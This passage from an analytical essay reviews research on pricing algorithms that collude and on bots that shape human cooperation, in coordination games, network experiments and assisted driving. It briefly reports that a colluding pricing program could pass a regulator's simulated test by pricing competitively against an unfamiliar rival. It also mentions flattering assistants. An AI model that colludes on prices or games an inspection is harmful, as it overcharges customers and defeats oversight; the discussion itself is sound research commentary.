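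In the United States, similar prices alone are not illegal. According to *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), courts look for "plus factors", such as a firm acting against its own interests in a way that makes sense only if its rivals do the same. Firms that share a software supplier run a greater risk. In more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs claimed that landlords had used RealPage's software to coordinate rents. They alleged that the supplier linked the landlords, who did not need to talk to each other. A Senate bill of January 2024, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), would have banned pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data.

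The EU's main rule on collusion is Article 101 of its founding treaty, which covers agreements and concerted practices between firms. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, the law could require firms to prove that their software had not contributed to an infringement, and could make the software's suppliers liable too.

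Calvano and colleagues, as well as Clark and Ershov, also propose that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets to look for rules that punish price cuts. The results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show how such a test could go wrong. A program that overcharges customers alongside the rival it trained with might price competitively against an unfamiliar one and pass. A program tested with its usual rival might appear to punish a price cut when it would respond the same way to a price rise. Inspectors would need to test each program with both its usual rival and unfamiliar ones, and to try price rises as well as cuts.

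## Effects on how people treat one another

When competing shops let software set their prices, shoppers can pay more without dealing with a program themselves. An algorithm can also change how people treat one another by affecting whom they meet, what they copy, who gives way and what they consider normal. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe these third-order effects.

### Random errors that end a deadlock

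In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 a colouring puzzle. Each player held one position in a network and chose green, orange or purple, seeing only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two linked players had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner it finished.

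In 180 of the 230 groups, bots took three of the 20 positions without the participants' knowledge. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to a colour that reduced its conflicts with its neighbours, or kept its colour if no switch would help. Some bots also picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions.

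A group can get stuck if everyone always picks the best colour available. Suppose there are only two colours, and two neighbours, Anna and Ben, are both orange. Each also has two green neighbours with no other links. Switching to green would end Anna's conflict with Ben but create two new ones, so she stays orange. Ben stays orange for the same reason, and the other four have no conflicts to fix. But if Anna switches by mistake, her two green neighbours will switch to orange, which solves the puzzle.

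Without bots, 20 of 30 groups finished, and the median time was 232 seconds. With central bots that chose at random 10% of the time, 17 of 20 groups finished, and the median fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of error rate and position differed clearly from the groups without bots.

Central bots that never chose at random reduced the number of conflicts but prolonged the deadlocks. When they chose at random 30% of the time, they shortened the deadlocks but created more conflicts overall. At 10%, they reduced the number of conflicts and shortened the deadlocks. Central bots helped more than bots at the edge because their random choices gave more neighbours a reason to reconsider.

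The 10% bots also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people made more random choices, and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Deadlocks decreased even between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

With nine combinations tested, chance alone would produce a p-value as low as the reported 0.015 about 13% of the time. Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. Among the groups without bots, those whose best-connected members made a moderate number of errors solved the puzzle most often. Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 more groups in which people knew about the bots, and these groups' times did not differ significantly from those of groups that didn't know.

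The puzzle tested coordination rather than willingness to make sacrifices, since everyone wanted the same result. The economist Gächter suggested applying the method to other networks and varying how much people gain from local and from global coordination. People might tolerate random choices less if these cost them money. Even in this game, people were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots made more errors.

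### Bots that rearrange connections

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used a game in which people's interests conflict. Groups of 16 played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, each person made one choice that applied to all their neighbours. They could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defect, which cost nothing and gave nothing. After each round, a few randomly chosen people could cut a link or form a new one, knowing what the other person had just done.

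In the versions with bots, each person started with a link to one bot. Some bots only played the game. Others always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person. The neighbour could decline.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A random change of links | 67.2% | 68.1% |
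| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that offered no links did not stop the decline in cooperation, whether they always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat may have failed because the penalty for defecting was too small. People began with 5.4 neighbours on average, so cooperating cost them about 27 cents a round, while a tit-for-tat bot could withhold only 10 cents from a defector.

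Cutting links to defectors makes cooperation less costly. Someone with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, pays 20 cents to cooperate and receives 20. If that person drops one defector, they pay 15 cents and gain 5 overall, but if they add a defector instead, they pay 25 cents and lose 5. Bots that offered new links to cooperators gave those cooperators more defectors to support. Random offers kept cooperation steady, so part of the benefit may come from having more chances to choose one's neighbours.

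Each version had only eight groups, and the most successful version happened to start with the least cooperation. The average starting rate across versions was 68%, so some of that version's rise may be a recovery from an unusually low start. But the low start can't explain why it finished 43 percentage points above the version without bots. The bots worked about as well when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots.

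Shirado and Christakis then tested a single bot with five links in a group of 16 people. It sought out cooperators and offered them the chance to drop neighbours who had defected. Once a person's neighbours were all cooperating, it introduced the person to another cooperator. Cooperation again rose well above the level in groups without bots. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's offers were introductions, which had lowered cooperation when bots made them from the start.

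The shape of a network may affect cooperation less than whether its links change in response to people's behaviour. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five network shapes, from separate cliques to a random network, in groups of 24. The shape had no significant effect on average contributions.

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting links to defectors as a form of decentralised ostracism. Their bots responded only to what people did in the last round, so they treated someone who defected in retaliation the same as someone who defected first. An online marketplace that recommended trading partners in this way could isolate a supplier over one late delivery that wasn't the supplier's fault.

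Bots can also change whom people meet by becoming attractive partners. In three experiments with 975 participants, Jiang (2025) found that bots behaved more generously than people. When the bots' identity was hidden, they were not chosen more often, because participants confused their behaviour with people's. Labelling the bots made participants less likely to choose them at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted the humans as participants learned how each kind of partner behaved. Labelling bots accurately can therefore leave some people with fewer human partners.

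### Driving assistance and taking turns

Earlier experiments suggested that drivers might exploit an automated car that always gives way. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied how two human drivers treat each other when their cars help with the driving. 150 pairs used the internet to drive small robotic cars towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, and less the longer they took. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%, so the fairest arrangement was to take turns giving way.

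In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove with no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering or both. Both drivers had the same system and knew it. The braking system stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. The steering system turned the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. In half of the pairs, drivers could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

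Shirado and colleagues counted the rounds that belonged to a sequence in which the drivers took turns giving way. Each figure in the table comes from 15 pairs.

| Assistance | Taking turns, no messages | Taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers begin taking turns when one gives way early enough for the other to notice and drive on, and the other returns the favour in the next round. Without messages, steering assistance reduced the share of rounds in which only one driver gave way from 34.6% to 4.7%, so drivers seldom had a favour to return. With assistance, they approached each other faster and usually let the system swerve both cars at once. When they could send messages, they sent fewer and often passed each other too quickly to receive them.

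Braking assistance left the decision to the driver and gave both sides more time. It raised one-sided giving way to 48.6%, but its effect on turn-taking could be due to chance.

### Whether the drivers lost anything

The steering system was good at avoiding head-on collisions, but its rule didn't depend on who had given way before. Whether that harmed the drivers depends on how much time they lose in an automatic swerve. Suppose a driver earns 10 points for an unobstructed drive and loses 4 of them by giving way. Drivers who take turns then average 8 points. The table shows what happens if they both drive straight instead.

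| Assistance | Cost of the automatic swerve | Both drive straight on | Take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 (they crash) | 8 |
| Steering | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Steering | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Taking turns is better for the pair only if the automatic swerve costs more than half as much as giving way. In the experiment, it apparently cost less than that. When messages were available, drivers with steering assistance earned 65 cents a round, while those without it earned 56 cents. The drivers with assistance also earned more than the pairs who took turns successfully.

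Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7% surcharge that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars at random, so the drivers did not choose to pay it. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings, which suggests that they valued the courtesy itself.

The stronger evidence of harm comes from the cars with both systems. The braking stop and the slow automatic swerve penalized driving straight on, so drivers would have done best by taking turns. Yet when they could send messages, these drivers took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for drivers without assistance. They knew that they could not crash head-on, and they sent fewer than half as many messages.

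Shirado and colleagues also scored how much each driver favoured their own interests over the other driver's. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of the time without assistance to 79.3% with steering assistance. The researchers interpret this as a change in people's social preferences, but the same preferences could produce both figures, because driving straight on does less harm to the other driver when both cars will swerve by themselves.

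### After the steering assistance is switched off

In another 30 pairs, all with messages, the researchers switched steering assistance on or off after round five. Drivers quickly stopped giving way once it was on. When it was turned off, they did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds, and their speed and use of messages didn't clearly change either.

The researchers conclude that the loss of reciprocity persisted, but this result comes from 15 pairs and five rounds of at most 30 seconds each. It therefore shows an effect lasting minutes at most, and with so few pairs, the researchers could easily have missed a recovery. The statistical test also compared these drivers with an estimate of how they would have driven with continued assistance. New pairs also need time to start taking turns, so to learn whether past assistance held these drivers back, researchers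 would have to compare them with new pairs in their first five unassisted rounds.

A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), again reports that AI assistance makes people more self-centred, even though more realistic surroundings encourage reciprocity.

Automation can also make drivers more considerate if they decide in advance how the car should behave. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle than when they drove it themselves. They attribute this to short-term selfish rewards being less prominent during programming than during driving. A manufacturer could combine the two approaches by letting owners choose a rule that returns favours, and then test whether drivers still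 take turns when they steer.

### From a bot partner to a human one

The drivers kept the same human partner throughout. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether people carry their experience with a bot over to someone new. In two experiments with 4,171 American adults, each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner labelled as a bot or a human. The partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

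People were less likely to cooperate with a new person if their first partner had been labeled a bot rather than a human. In the second experiment, the bot label lowered the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by 26%. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would then do so about 53% of the time. In the first experiment, the odds were 52% lower, which would reduce the same 60% to about 42%.

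The second experiment gives the more reliable estimate. In the first, both members of each new pair had met the same kind of partner, so they could reinforce each other's behaviour. Those who had met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their second partner was a real person. In the second, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

The first partner's strategy also mattered. The table shows how people in the second experiment compared with those whose first partner had chosen at random.

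| First partner's strategy | Cooperation with the next person |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Higher at first, but the benefit was gone by about round 5 |
| Always cooperate | Higher at first, but the benefit was gone by about round 3 |
| Always defect | Similar at first, then lower from round 4 to the end |

The strategy had a similar effect whether the first partner was labeled a bot or a human. By the experiment's estimates, the strategy could also matter more than the label at first, with people who had met a tit-for-tat bot cooperating more with the next person than people who had met a supposed human who chose at random.

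Harrell and Traeger conclude that interacting with bots reduces later cooperation between people. But everyone in their experiments first played with either a supposed bot or a supposed human, so meeting a bot may have made people less cooperative, or meeting a supposed human may have made them more so. Adding a group that went straight to the second game would help separate these explanations. The difference matters to a firm that replaces its purchasing clerks with software, because its suppliers might become less cooperative with other people, or might only lose the good effects of dealing with a clerk.

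Lower empathy may explain part of the difference. Before the first game, people reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human, and those who reported less also cooperated less with the next person. Adjusting for these answers reduced the 26% difference in odds to 18%. But Harrell and Traeger did not vary empathy, so some other attitude could have caused both the answers and the behaviour.

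### From habits to norms

People now talk with AI systems for far longer than these experiments lasted. According to Yasseri and colleagues, Gu and co-authors proposed in 2026 that habits from such conversations carry over into how people treat one another. For instance, someone used to an assistant that always agrees might become less patient with a colleague who objects. Gu and co-authors suggest that flattering systems may strengthen the effect. Their paper reviews early evidence and offers a hypothesis, but does not establish how common such habits are or how long they last.

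A machine's behavior can also improve how people treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues cite an experiment by Traeger and co-authors (2020) in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among the people in their teams.

Other claims about whole societies rest on simulations. Yasseri and colleagues describe a model in which political bots increase polarisation, and experiments in which populations consisting only of language models form shared conventions. Such work can identify mechanisms to look for, but it can't show how strong they are among people, who are also influenced by friends, employers and past experience.

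Yasseri and colleagues point out that a social norm requires shared expectations that people reinforce over many encounters. A habit carried over from a machine is therefore not enough on its own. For example, a supplier may carry over curtness to a human buyer after a bad month with a purchasing program, but this becomes a norm only when buyers expect curtness and suppliers see no reason to apologise for it.

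To find out whether this happens, researchers could randomly assign workplaces either an agreeable assistant or a blunter one and follow them for a year or more. They would record how colleagues treat each other when no assistant is involved, and what they expect from each other. They would also need to observe new employees who have never used the assistant. If these newcomers adopt the same manners, they must have learned them from their colleagues.
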